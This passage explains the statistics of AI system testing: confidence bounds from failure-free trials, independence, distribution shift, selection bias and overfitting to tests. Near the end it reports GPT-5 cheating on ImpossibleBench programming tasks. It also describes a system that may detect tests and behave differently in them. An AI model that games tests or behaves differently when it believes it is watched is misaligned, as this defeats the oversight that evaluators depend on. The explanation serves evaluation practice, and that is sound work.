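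### What 300 successful trials show

Random trials do give a rate. Suppose a plan works in 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994,

or about 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

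The calculation requires independent trials. Suppose the testers ran the plan 30 times on each of ten machines, and it always works or always fails on a given machine. Those 300 runs count as only ten trials, and the testers can conclude only that the plan fails on fewer than about 26 per cent of machines. Replaying a recording 300 times in a deterministic emulator counts as one trial.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. If a cyclic position arises by accident in one in 10,000 games of Go, a sample of 300 ordinary games has a 97 per cent chance of containing none. The 1 per cent bound would be correct for ordinary games, but it would be useless against an opponent who creates the position every time.

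### Tests have quirks too

A test is an environment with its own scoring, timing and starting conditions. When people use test results to choose between plans, they become part of the optimiser, and the test's quirks affect which plan they keep.

Suppose the testers have 20 plans, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time. Each plan has a 4.9 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. If the testers pick that plan and report its perfect record, their stated confidence of 95 per cent is wrong, because they chose the plan for a record that was due to luck. They can correct this by running the chosen plan through 300 new trials. If the plans instead differ in how well they exploit an error in the test, the new trials must also use a different test.

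Repairing a plan after each failure has a similar effect. Every repair uses information from the test, so the final version may handle only the conditions that the testers tried. The testers can detect this by keeping some conditions secret until the end and using them only once.

The choice of tasks can mislead testers even when the system has not adapted to the test. In ImpossibleBench, a strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small programming tasks but not in large software projects. Testers who used only the small tasks would have concluded that the prompt worked.

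A capable system may also be able to tell a test from real use. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, even a million independent trials will measure only how it behaves in tests. Testers can make their trials more realistic by drawing them from real use, starting with tasks where a failure would do little damage. But these trials leave out the tasks where a failure would do the most damage, which a system could also recognise.
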